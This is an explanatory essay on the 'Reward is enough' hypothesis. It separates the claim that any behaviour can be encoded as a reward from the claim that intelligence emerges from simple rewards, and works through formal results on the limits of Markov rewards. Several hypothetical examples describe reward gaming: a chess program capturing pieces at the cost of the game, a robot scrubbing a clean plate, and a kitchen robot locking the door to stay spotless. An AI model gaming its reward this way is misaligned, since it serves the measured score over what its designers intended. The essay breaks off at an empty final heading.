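# Encoding a behaviour as a reward, and the stronger claim that intelligence arises from many different rewards

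## Reward, behaviour and the two claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. The system acts, receives a reward, and changes its behaviour to increase the total over time, without being shown the right action. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go and chess, robot arms that grip objects and, more recently, large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots.

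In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, who all worked at the AI company DeepMind, proposed that the pursuit of reward could account for intelligence as a whole, including perception, language and social skill. They also granted a smaller claim, that a suitably chosen reward can produce any behaviour. The two are easily confused, but the larger claim is much stronger. If true, it describes a route to artificial general intelligence, whereas the smaller claim is mostly about what rewards can describe.

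### The vocabulary, in a kitchen

In a robot that cleans a kitchen, the *agent* is the part that makes the decisions, and the *environment* is everything else, including the children who spill juice on the floor. Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), count the robot's motors, linkages and sensors as environment, because the agent cannot change them at will. Whatever computes the reward is also part of the environment, since the reward defines the task and an agent that could rewrite it would have no fixed task.

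At each time step, the agent receives the *state*, a description of the situation (where the robot stands, which plates are dirty, what the gripper holds), and picks an *action*, such as lifting a plate or turning on the tap. One step later it receives a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. A *policy* is the rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The agent learns by changing its policy based on experience.

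What the agent has to maximise is the *return*, the total of its rewards over time. If the job has a natural end, a plain sum will do. For a robot that works on indefinitely the sum may be infinite, so the usual definition *discounts* later rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after that, and the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot can either wipe the counter, for an immediate reward of 3, or soak and scrub the pans, for rewards of 0, 0 and then 10. Scrubbing is better with γ = 0.9, when its return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, but wiping is better with γ = 0.5, when the return from scrubbing falls to 2.5. The best behaviour therefore depends on γ, even in the same kitchen with the same rewards. An *optimal policy* is one whose expected return, from every state, is at least as high as that of any other policy.

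A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions and rewards, plus the probability p(s′, r | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ with reward r. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the current state and action are known, earlier history makes no difference to what happens next. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that matters for the future. If it matters whether the robot has already put soap in the dishwasher, the state has to include that fact. When the sets of states, actions and rewards are finite, at least one optimal policy always exists. In the looser set-up used by Silver and colleagues, the agent may see only part of the situation, chooses actions based on its whole history, and has limited memory and limited time to compute while the world keeps changing.

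Now suppose the robot's owner has to decide what to reward. Under a *movement reward*, somebody writes down the correct movement for every situation, and the robot gets a point each time it makes that movement. Under a *cleanliness reward*, a person inspects the kitchen now and then, and the robot gets more points the cleaner it is. Both are formally rewards, and if the script is good, a perfect learner might behave identically under either. But under the movement reward, whoever wrote the script has already worked out how to clean a kitchen, whereas under the cleanliness reward the robot has to work it out.

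Sutton and Barto advise designers to use reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In their example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them even at the cost of losing the game. A robot that earns a point per scrubbing stroke might likewise keep scrubbing a clean plate. The same contrast appears in animal experiments. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation between Sutton and Stephen Hanson, a researcher with a background in animal behaviour, Hanson describes a rat that gets food for pressing a lever. The rat may use its mouth or either paw, or occasionally just bump into the lever. The exact movement matters only if the experimenter requires the right front paw and three particular fingers.

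### The passage

In the third section of their paper, Silver and colleagues grant that, in principle, maximising a reward "explicitly chosen to induce that behaviour" can encode any behaviour. They call their own hypothesis "much stronger" because it holds that intelligence and its abilities will "implicitly arise" in the service of maximising "one of many possible reward signals". The two claims differ mainly in what the designer chooses. To encode a behaviour explicitly, a designer picks the behaviour first and then finds a reward to match, whereas under the stronger hypothesis the designer picks some practical goal and the agent develops the abilities because it cannot do well at the goal without them.

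As examples of encoding a behaviour as a reward, they give one reward for correctly identifying objects and another for producing a syntactically correct sentence.

To encode object recognition as a reward, let the state be a picture and the action a label. The agent receives 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The policy with the highest return labels every picture correctly, so maximising this reward produces object recognition. But giving the reward requires a person or device that can already identify the right label for each picture. This is close to ordinary supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, except that the correct labels are used to compute a reward.

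In the sentence example, the actions are words, and a grammar checker gives a reward of 1 for each string that parses. An agent that maximises this reward will produce grammatical sentences, but they need not be informative, truthful or varied. A policy that outputs "the dog barks" for ever gets the maximum reward. A designer who also wanted relevance would have to add a reward for it, and then another for any other quality that was still missing.

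Both examples resemble the approach that Silver and colleagues argue against. They open by describing a tradition that gives each ability its own purpose-built goal, such as parsing and sentiment analysis for language, or object segmentation and recognition for perception. Anyone can restate those goals as rewards. Doing so would make the whole tradition reinforcement learning in name, but it would not change where the abilities come from, so the encoding claim cannot support the paper's argument.

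The paper's own example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. The paper argues that, to do well, the robot would need several abilities that are not themselves rewarded. It would need perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, memory to find them again, language to anticipate messes from what people in the kitchen say, and enough social skill to persuade small children to be tidier.

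The hypothesis applies only to a "good" agent, meaning one that succeeds in collecting a lot of reward, perhaps by algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. It is a further conjecture that agents that learn from experience will get that far, and Silver and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee about how much experience it would take. Hanson asked Sutton why the paper left out how an agent builds its internal models of the world. Sutton answered that the paper was about the problem, not methods for solving it: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution."

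### Three statements that sound alike

People often confuse these two claims with a third, the *reward hypothesis*, partly because of its name. This is Sutton's older thesis that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Sutton in 2004. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues warn against confusing it with their own "reward-is-enough" hypothesis, which concerns the abilities that arise from pursuing any one such goal.

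The *encoding claim* is that for every behaviour there is some reward whose maximisation produces it. The reward hypothesis is that for every goal there is some reward that expresses it. The *emergence claim* differs from both because it starts from the reward. It holds that maximising almost any of a large class of rewards in a rich enough environment will bring about intelligence and its abilities.

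The encoding claim is closely related to the reward hypothesis, since both are about what rewards can express, but the encoding claim is about behaviours rather than goals. A clean kitchen is a goal that many different policies would achieve, whereas a script of movements is a behaviour. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, illustrate the reward hypothesis with a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who receives only rewards. The question is whether Alice can always find a reward that conveys the task. The lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* put this formally, as the claim that for any task and any environment there is a reward function that realises the task in that environment. Neither version addresses what else Bob will have learned by the time he can do the task.

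Bowling and colleagues see a drawback in defining goals by behaviour. If a goal is simply a policy, an agent has little to do beyond "simply executing a goal's defining policy". Rewarding a robot for specified movements has this problem, because the robot may behave impeccably but the intelligence will have gone into specifying the movements. Bowling and colleagues instead define a goal as a preference between possible histories of what the agent sees and does, which leaves the agent to find the behaviour.

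The reward hypothesis does not establish the emergence claim, but the two get confused partly because a short argument seems to lead from one to the other. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If all goals are rewards, then a system that can maximise reward in general is intelligent, and Sutton told Hanson that this is true "almost by definition". Bowling and colleagues similarly infer from the hypothesis that success at reinforcement learning would suffice for building AI. But this argument concerns a system that can maximise any reward a designer gives it, whereas the emergence claim predicts that an agent with one reward, say for a clean kitchen, will acquire broad abilities. Whether the agent does so depends on what abilities it needs to keep a kitchen clean in its environment, which a definition of intelligence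 can't establish.

Either claim could be true without the other. If every ability needed its own specially designed reward, the encoding claim could be true, but the emergence claim would be false. The emergence claim could also be true if the encoding claim were false. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current situation, and Bowling and colleagues show that the reward hypothesis holds only for goals that meet certain conditions. A robot rewarded for cleanliness might still learn to see, remember and plan, because its reward has to express only one sufficiently hard goal, not every goal.

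### Two readings of "diverse rewards"

The phrase "many possible reward signals" is itself ambiguous. It may mean that any one of many rewards would be enough for intelligence to arise, so it hardly matters which one a designer picks (the *any-one reading*). Or it may mean that training a single agent on many rewards at once makes it general (the *many-at-once reading*).

Silver and colleagues mean that any one of many rewards could be enough for intelligence to arise. They write of "one of" many signals, and they describe general intelligence as the result of maximising "a singular reward in a single, complex environment". On their view, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would still need to perceive, move about and handle objects if its reward were instead a healthy-eating index or positive feedback from the user. They use a variety of rewards to explain why bats echolocate and chimpanzees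 use tools, but each creature has its own reward and its own environment. University course slides based on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, give a more cautious version, that the hypothesis "may be true for many simple reward signals in many environments". The slides add that most environments in reinforcement learning research are definitely not rich enough.

Much of the later work on language models has followed the many-at-once reading. NVIDIA used to train its models on different tasks in separate stages, but it trained the models in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) on all of them simultaneously, using environments for tasks including mathematics, competitive coding, search, chat and tool use. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), one unified stage of training also covered office work, safety and the use of a computer terminal. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built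 1,000 synthetic environments based on everyday scenarios and trained agents only in those. The agents generalised well to three benchmarks outside the training set.

*RLVE* (2025) provides the clearest measurement of the effect. It introduces 400 environments that generate problems and check the answers by program, and uses all of them jointly to train a small but strong reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing its original training raised the score by only 0.49 points, with more than three times the computing power. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using many environments, because the new environments also adjust their difficulty as the model improves. But in a separate test of the collection's size, training on more environments consistently gave better general reasoning.

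Formally, one can turn the many-at-once reading into the other. If one combines all 400 environments into one large environment whose state includes the current problem, the 400 rewards become a single reward. Silver and colleagues themselves allow a reward to be a weighted combination of objectives. The real difference is where the variety comes from. In their kitchen example, the robot must be able to do a great many things to earn one plain reward, because the world itself is varied. In a suite of 400 environments, the designers add the variety one environment at a time, and each reward on its own looks much like the encoding examples, since it is given for a skill that somebody chose in advance.

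NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) goes further in that direction. After training the larger of its two models across diverse environments, the company trained specialised "teacher" models for video reasoning, for using tools with images and for alignment, and merged their skills into one model.

Results of this kind can still show improvement on tasks that no reward covered, which encoding alone would not predict. They bear on whether broad training produces broad ability. To test the any-one reading, an experimenter would have to keep one rich environment fixed, change the reward, and see whether the same abilities developed each time.

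## How any behaviour can be written as a reward, and where this fails

The encoding claim is easier to check than the emergence claim because its simplest form has a proof of a few lines, given in an appendix to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). The encoding can fail when a designer wants something other than one fixed policy, such as a free choice between several policies or deliberate randomness.

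### Paying an agent to follow a script

Take any Markov decision process, remove its rewards, and pick any policy π. Then define a new reward:

R(s, a) = 0 if π ever takes action a in state s, and −1 if it never does.

No reward is above 0, so no policy can have a return above 0. An agent that follows π never receives a negative reward, so its return is 0 from every state, which makes π optimal.

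Suppose the kitchen robot's script is to turn on the tap at the sink and pick up a plate at the table. A robot that follows the script for nine steps and then does something else on the tenth loses γ⁹, or about 0.39 if γ = 0.9. A later deviation loses less, but always something. The recipe works equally well for a script of smashing every plate. It doesn't use the transition probabilities, so whoever writes the reward needn't know what any of the actions do, but they need the whole script, as with the movement reward.

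An agent that maximises reward may learn any optimal policy, so making π optimal does not guarantee that the agent will follow π unless π is the only optimal policy. If π is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, then the reward penalises all but one action in each state. Every other policy has a return below 0 from at least one state, so π is the only optimal policy. But suppose π tosses a coin to choose between wiping the counter and scrubbing the pans. Neither action is penalised, so a robot that only ever wipes does just as well. As Skalse and colleagues point out, any policy that avoids the actions π avoids is also optimal under this reward.

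The encoding claim would be almost trivial if it did not require the desired policy to be the only optimal one. The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers look for a reward that would account for observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) works out the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy then ties with a return of 0. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, calls such solutions "just silly" and explains that Ng and Russell avoided them by recasting the search as an optimisation problem, to find a reward that separates the desired policy from the others. The 0 and −1 reward does separate them, at least when the desired policy is deterministic.

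### What Debreu proved

Silver and colleagues don't give this construction. In the sentence where they grant the encoding claim, they cite only the economist Gerard Debreu's "Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function" (1954), which is about a different problem.

Debreu starts with a person who ranks the options in some set. The ranking must be complete (the person can compare any two options, if only to call them equally good), transitive (someone who ranks x above y and y above z also ranks x above z) and continuous (if x ranks above y, so do options close enough to x). Roughly, the set must also contain a countable list of options that come arbitrarily close to all the rest. Debreu proved that under such conditions some function u gives each option a number, with u(x) at least as large as u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y.

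Continuity rules out some preferences. An owner might always prefer the cleaner kitchen, however small the difference, and consider the time taken only when two kitchens are equally clean. If cleanliness and time can both vary continuously, no assignment of numbers matches this ranking. Each level of cleanliness would need its own separate stretch of the number line, with room for faster and slower ways of reaching it. There are uncountably many levels of cleanliness, but only countably many such stretches fit on the line without overlapping.

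Even when Debreu's u exists, it scores a whole outcome, such as an evening's work in the kitchen, whereas an agent gets its reward at each step. There may be no way to split the evening's score into rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

The other problem arises when outcomes depend on chance. Debreu's theorem only requires the numbers to be in the right order, so scores of 0, 1 and 2 represent a ranking of three evenings just as well as 0, 1 and 10. But a reinforcement learning agent maximises expected return, which depends on the gaps between the scores, so its behaviour can change with the scale, and the theorem doesn't determine which scale is right. On the first scale, a gamble with equal chances of the best and worst evenings has an expected score of 1, the same as the middle evening for certain. On the second, the gamble has an expected score of 5, so the agent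 will choose it.

The citation therefore doesn't support the claim well. Anyone can assign numbers to a ranking of a finite list of policies without a theorem, and the theorem doesn't provide a reward at each step, if that is what's needed. The claim is correct for deterministic policies, but the algebra above is a better reason to believe it.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A designer often wants something looser or more detailed than a single policy. Abel and colleagues consider three ways a designer might define a task: naming a set of acceptable policies, ranking policies from better to worse, or ranking trajectories, which are runs of states and actions of a fixed length. A ranking of trajectories can express a task such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks of each kind have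 no matching Markov reward.

A simple example is the task "always move in the same direction" for an agent on a grid. Four policies are acceptable (always left, always right, always up, always down), but no Markov reward ranks all four above every other policy. An environment with two states and two actions is enough to show why.

Suppose the robot carries plates from the sink to the table and goes back for more, with a kitchen island in between. At either end it can go round the island clockwise or anticlockwise, and either way it arrives at the other end. The owner doesn't care which direction the robot uses, as long as it is always the same one. At the sink, let the reward be x for going clockwise and x′ for anticlockwise. At the table, let the rewards be y and y′. The robot alternates between the two places, so a policy that earns x at the sink and y at the table has a return, starting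 from the sink, of

x + γy + γ²x + γ³y + … = (x + γy) / (1 − γ²).

The divisor is the same for all four deterministic policies, so it can be left out of the comparison:

| At the sink | At the table | Return × (1 − γ²) | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| clockwise | clockwise | x + γy | yes |
| anticlockwise | anticlockwise | x′ + γy′ | yes |
| clockwise | anticlockwise | x + γy′ | no |
| anticlockwise | clockwise | x′ + γy | no |

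The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to x + x′ + γ(y + y′), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy had a higher return than each unacceptable one, the first total would be larger. The totals are equal whatever the four rewards are, so no Markov reward expresses the task. The proof doesn't require the acceptable policies to have equal returns, so allowing their returns to differ doesn't help.

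The equal totals also limit which rankings of policies a reward can produce. If all four returns differ, the best and worst policies must be in the same half of the table, because otherwise the two halves could not have equal totals. A reward can therefore produce only 8 of the 24 possible strict rankings. Skalse and colleagues study a slightly different two-state environment, where the action determines the next state, and find that rewards can produce half of the strict rankings. Rankings of trajectories are limited in the same way, because the robot's return over two steps is the expression in the table.

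*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the exact condition for a set of policies to be the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward. There must be a list of allowed actions for each state, and the set must contain every policy that chooses only from those lists, and no others. Any such set can be produced by a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others. Conversely, all optimal policies for a given reward agree on the value of each action in each state, so the allowed actions are the ones with the highest value there. "Always go the same way round" fails because both directions would have to be allowed in both states, which would also allow policies that mix them.

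A Markov reward fails for the same reason in rock, paper, scissors. Throwing each with a probability of one third is optimal only if all three throws have the same expected reward, and then always throwing rock is optimal too. Skalse and Abate conclude that no Markov reward makes the even mixture the only optimal policy.

These failures matter less than they may seem to. An owner who wants the robot to move consistently can get this by choosing clockwise as the script and using the 0 and −1 reward. The owner can't, however, use a reward to allow either direction while forbidding the robot to mix them. Another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples is weaker still. Its two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, and Alice accepts only one of them. If returns are counted from the starting state, no reward can separate the two policies, but someone watching the agent couldn't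 tell them apart either.

Rankings matter more in practice. Skalse and Abate call the single-policy version of the question "rather trivial" and prefer to define a task as a ranking of all policies, because a learning algorithm will rarely find the best policy in a complex environment. The reward therefore also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. The 0 and −1 reward does this badly because it ranks policies by how often and how early they depart from the prescribed behaviour. A robot that drops a stack of plates once a day outranks one that frequently wipes the counter in the wrong order.

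### How common the failures are

The return of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weight on each state and action is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes that action in that state. The requirement that the acceptable policies tie and the rest do worse can therefore be written as a list of linear equations and inequalities. Abel and colleagues use this to build an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm only has to check the bad policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action. If the designer is limited to a fixed, finite list of reward values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

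They then ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, so the counterexamples are not isolated cases. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, which fits the island example, where the two acceptable policies differ in every state. Abel and colleagues warn that such trends may depend on the small environments they chose.

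A further problem arises when the designer isn't sure about the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate give the natural example of requiring that the agent always be *able* to return to where it started. The agent must avoid places from which it couldn't return, but it doesn't have to go back. In a known environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalise entering them. The list differs between environments, and no ordinary reward function covers every case. Skalse and Abate object that drawing up the list takes detailed knowledge of the environment, when much of the point of reinforcement learning is to set tasks in environments nobody has mapped.

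### Adding memory

All the failures so far are for Markov rewards. Silver and colleagues allow the reward, like everything else the environment produces, to depend on the entire history of observations and actions. Several of the behaviours in the counterexamples can then be written as rewards.

For the robot and the island, the designer only needs to keep track of the direction of the last trip. The first trip earns a reward of 0 in either direction. After that, repeating the last direction earns 0 and changing it earns −1. The robot can start either way, but must keep going that way to avoid the penalty. The designer can treat this as a reward that depends on history, or add the last direction to the state, which makes the reward Markov again.

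Bowling and colleagues describe a general version. Suppose a utility function u gives a number to every history, and the designer wants the agent to maximise its expected value. At each step, pay the change in utility:

reward = u(history after this step) − u(history before this step).

Without discounting, these rewards sum to the utility of the final history minus that of the empty history, because the intermediate terms cancel. An agent that maximises the expected sum therefore maximises expected utility.

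Bowling and colleagues note that computing this reward generally requires storing the complete history, which may be more than a limited agent or observer can manage. Learning also gets harder, because the agent may never see the same history twice. Even with only two possible actions and nothing else to observe, there are more than a billion different histories of thirty steps. Repairing the island task takes little memory only because one remembered direction can replace the whole history.

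Risk aversion is a more practical case. Silver and colleagues list risk-averse utilities among what a reward can represent, but Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can't turn an existing return into a risk-averse version of itself. Their example is someone who prefers a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Such a person values each extra unit less than the one before. Skalse and Abate show that, with a fixed discount rate of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories the same way, their returns differ only in scale and by a constant. Neither return can therefore be a version of the other in which each extra unit counts for less than the one before. The two positions are compatible if the state includes the running total, because the reward can then depend on how much the agent has already collected, which affects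 whether a gamble is worth taking.

Adding memory to the state doesn't let a reward enforce random play in rock, paper, scissors. If the reward is for keeping the three counts equal, a player who throws rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation does perfectly. In a finite Markov decision process, some deterministic policy always maximises the expected sum of rewards, however much history the state contains. To enforce randomness, the designer has to change the objective. A common choice is entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour to the return, so the agent no longer maximises reward alone. With that bonus, a reward of zero everywhere makes the even mixture the only optimal policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch characterise all the rewards that lead to a given policy under this objective.

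### Which goals fit

The examples show that some tasks have a Markov reward and others don't, but they don't give a general rule. Bowling and colleagues give one for goals understood as preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories. A Markov reward can express such a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

Two of the axioms are familiar from Debreu. Preferences must be complete, so that any two gambles are comparable, and transitive. The third axiom is independence. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same coin with a banana on heads. The fourth is continuity. If a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate must be exactly as good as the banana. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences satisfy these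 four axioms exactly when they amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function. Their result covers chance, which Debreu's did not, and it provides the u in the reward based on changes in utility.

The fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, turns a utility for whole histories into a payment at each step. Take two possible futures and put the same experience in front of both. The axiom allows the strength of preference between them to shrink, by a discount factor that may depend on the experience, but never to reverse. The utility of an experience t followed by a history h is then

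u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is a reward that depends only on t. The owner of the island kitchen breaks this axiom. After a clockwise trip from the sink, the owner wants the robot to go clockwise from the table, and after an anticlockwise trip the preference flips. A discount factor can't be negative, so no choice of γ allows for that.

Goals that break only the fifth axiom can be repaired with memory. Goals that break any of the first four can't, because they have no utility function over histories. Goals that limit an average are an example. Suppose an owner wants as much cleaning as possible, provided that the robot breaks no more than one plate a week on average. A thorough plan that breaks two plates a week is unacceptable, so a gentler plan that breaks one is better. Now suppose a coin flip decides each week whether the robot follows the chosen plan or stays switched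 off. Both plans then meet the limit, and the thorough one is better because it cleans more. Mixing both plans with the same alternative has reversed the preference, which the independence axiom forbids. Bowling and colleagues construct such a case and conclude that these goals fall outside what they mean by goals and purposes.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the reward hypothesis among the field's unexamined assumptions and question whether the axioms are reasonable demands on a goal. Their main objection is to completeness, which requires that any two outcomes be ranked as better, worse or equal. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they suggest that happiness and justice may not be comparable, and they doubt that a walk on the beach and a breakfast can be measured on the same scale. Incomparable things differ from equally good ones in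 that a small improvement to one may not settle the choice between them. They also object to independence, citing the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The two choices differ only in the outcome that both options share 89% of the time, which is a million dollars in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence requires that a shared outcome not affect which option is preferred, so it rules out this combination of preferences.

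Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of this sort by arguing that people may choose inconsistently while pursuing consistent goals. They may be right, but their theorem assumes consistent goals, so it can't show that people have them.

More recent work treats reward as one of several languages for describing goals. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a sentence and preferences between policies to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different reward functions mean the same thing if they rank all policies the same way. On this view, the theorems above are about how much the language of rewards can express. Abel and Ho list other languages, such as temporal logic, which can refer to the order of events, and programs that compute rewards. They note that Markov rewards remain popular because dynamic programming,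 the standard way of computing good policies one step at a time, works well with them. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, would drop the reward function. Their method computes the probability of reaching a goal without breaking a constraint, and they argue that such predictions are easier to combine, reuse and check than a total of rewards.

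These disputes are about goals, and they affect the encoding claim less than the reward hypothesis. Even if an owner can't compare tidiness with kindness to the children, the robot still does one thing or another in each situation. This behaviour is a policy, and if the policy is deterministic, the 0 and −1 reward encodes it.

### The claim that survives

In any finite Markov decision process, every deterministic policy has a Markov reward under which it is the only optimal policy. If the policy depends on the past, the reward needs access to the same information about the past. Skalse and colleagues credit Jan Leike and colleagues with showing in 2018 that history-dependent rewards can make any such behaviour optimal. A random policy can also be optimal, but it can't be the only optimal policy under an ordinary expected return. A Markov reward can make exactly the policies in a given set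 optimal only if the set contains every policy that chooses from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state, and no others. It can represent a full set of preferences between histories only if those preferences satisfy the five axioms.

Silver and colleagues' examples are well within these limits. Naming the object in a picture is a deterministic policy. Producing a grammatical sentence of limited length is a menu if the state includes the words so far, because at each point the agent may choose any word that still leaves a way to finish the sentence correctly.

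## The case that abilities arise from simple rewards in rich environments

A designer has to know a behaviour before encoding it as a reward. Silver and colleagues look to the environment to explain abilities that nobody specified. Their formal hypothesis is that intelligence, with all its abilities, serves to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. Under this hypothesis, an animal or a machine sees, remembers and plans because doing so helps it get reward.

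Someone could accept this as an account of animals and still doubt that anyone will build an intelligent machine by choosing a simple reward. The emergence claim is the bolder prediction that choosing a simple reward would work in a rich enough environment.

### Nuts, dishes and pebbles

In Silver and colleagues' first example, a squirrel's brain is the agent, its body is part of the environment, and the reward is satiation. They argue that to stay fed, the squirrel needs perception to identify good nuts, some knowledge of what nuts are, and motor control to collect them. It also needs planning to choose where to hide the nuts, memory to find them again, and enough social intelligence to bluff about their location to prevent theft. Only eating reduces hunger, but a squirrel without these abilities would eat less.

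Even when the reward is simple, a squirrel needs a general skill at handling nuts just to pick one up. Nuts vary in size and shape, and they may lie on a branch or under leaves or soil. It may be windy or snowing, and the squirrel's body changes with age and injury, so a fixed sequence of movements would soon fail.

The kitchen robot faces the same problem with dishes. Its reward depends only on how clean the kitchen is, but to earn it the robot has to recognise plates that may be half hidden in a pile, caked with food, damaged or obscured by glare.

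In the last example, an agent gets +1 each time it collects a round pebble. Silver and colleagues use it to argue against the idea that only a carefully constructed reward could produce general intelligence. The agent has to tell round pebbles from other stones, pick them up, find its way to pebble beaches and store what it collects. Understanding waves and tides would let it work out where the pebbles will be. It could collect more by using tools and vehicles or by persuading people to help. It could also quarry rock and shape new pebbles, invent better technology, or build a corporation that collects pebbles.

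How many of these abilities the agent needs depends on how many pebbles count as success. Suppose that combing one beach by hand yields 500 pebbles a day, using a truck yields 20,000, and running a company yields ten million. An agent could reach 500 with good eyesight, a gripper and a sense of direction, but it would need engineering and persuasion to reach the millions. This reward has no obvious upper limit, which helps the argument because another ability can always bring in more pebbles. Satiation and cleanliness do have limits, so once the squirrel is full or the kitchen is spotless, a further ability is useful only for keeping things that way.

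These are thought experiments. Silver and colleagues write that the squirrel and the robot must "presumably" have the abilities listed, and they don't test whether a less able agent could do as well.

### The argument in three premises

The examples share an argument that Silver and colleagues never set out formally, but it needs three premises:

1. In a rich environment, no agent can get a high return without certain abilities, such as perception, memory and planning.
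2. This is true for many different rewards, and the abilities are largely the same each time.
3. Some agent can learn to get a high return in such an environment.

If an agent cannot get a high return without perception, then any agent that gets a high return has perception. This logic is why Silver and colleagues can write that behaviour which maximises reward "must necessarily exhibit those abilities". They are talking about environments so complex that success requires the abilities, so the necessity is part of the assumption. It remains open whether a particular environment is like that or contains some easier way to get the reward. The kitchen robot might find that it can keep the room spotless by locking the door. It would then not need language to anticipate messes or social skill to deal with the children.

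An agent with unlimited memory could also avoid learning, by storing the best action for every possible history. Silver and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent's memory is limited and that the world contains far more to know than the agent can store. An early human might be born in the Arctic, and need to know about polar bears and building with ice, or in Africa, and need to know about lions and building with mud. The same person might later face locusts or a war, or go blind. Nobody could be born with the knowledge for all these lives, so people have to learn what their own lives require. Silver and colleagues accept that some knowledge has to be innate, since a newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn anything.

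Silver and colleagues argue that the squirrel, like the kitchen robot, would need much the same abilities if it had another goal, such as surviving as long as possible, reproducing or avoiding pain. They conclude that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal". But these goals are closely related (a starving squirrel does badly at all of them), so it isn't surprising that they need similar abilities. Pebble collecting is a better example because the reward has nothing to do with staying alive. The claim also covers many rewards but not all, since an agent rewarded for keeping still would need hardly any abilities.

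### From ideal behaviour to agents that learn

The argument so far is mostly about behaviour, regardless of how it arose. If a programmer wrote a perfect squirrel by hand, its behaviour would still show perception and memory. Silver and colleagues call their main hypothesis "agnostic to the nature of the agent". They separately conjecture that powerful agents that learn by trial and error in complex environments will in practice become intelligent.

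They reason that if an agent can continually adjust its behaviour to increase its reward, it must eventually develop any ability it repeatedly needs. But a real learner may stop improving long before that. A pebble collector that starts in a desert might never find a pebble, so its reward would always be 0 and it would have nothing to learn from. Another might collect pebbles on one beach so well that every small change in its behaviour lowers its reward, even though a large change, such as learning to drive, would raise it.

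Silver and colleagues concede much of this. They offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that how quickly and how fully any abilities emerge will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the assumptions built into it. They also accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

Proponents of the hypothesis have an answer to the worry that a single number at each step is too little to learn from. An agent can learn to predict its future reward from what it observes now, and use each new prediction to correct the previous one. It then has something to learn from at every step, even if rewards are rare. It can also learn to predict its observations and use those predictions for planning, or learn by watching other agents. These methods can all serve the original reward, so they are consistent with the hypothesis, but they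 make it harder to tell how much of an ability is due to the reward and how much to the designers' choice of methods.

The claim about behaviour could be true even if the conjecture about learners is false. Suppose living like a squirrel requires planning, but no algorithm can learn to plan from hunger alone in a reasonable time. The hypothesis would still explain why squirrels plan, but it would not provide a practical way to build a system that plans.

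Evidence from nature has the same limitation. Silver and colleagues regard reproductive success as one possible reward, and evolution as a method of maximising it. On their account, evolution may explain the brain a baby starts with, and trial-and-error learning may explain how that brain develops into an adult one. An intelligent animal is therefore some evidence that intelligence was useful in its environment. It is much weaker evidence that a machine could become intelligent by learning from scratch, because the animal started with a brain that had evolved over a very long time.

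### What one reward explains

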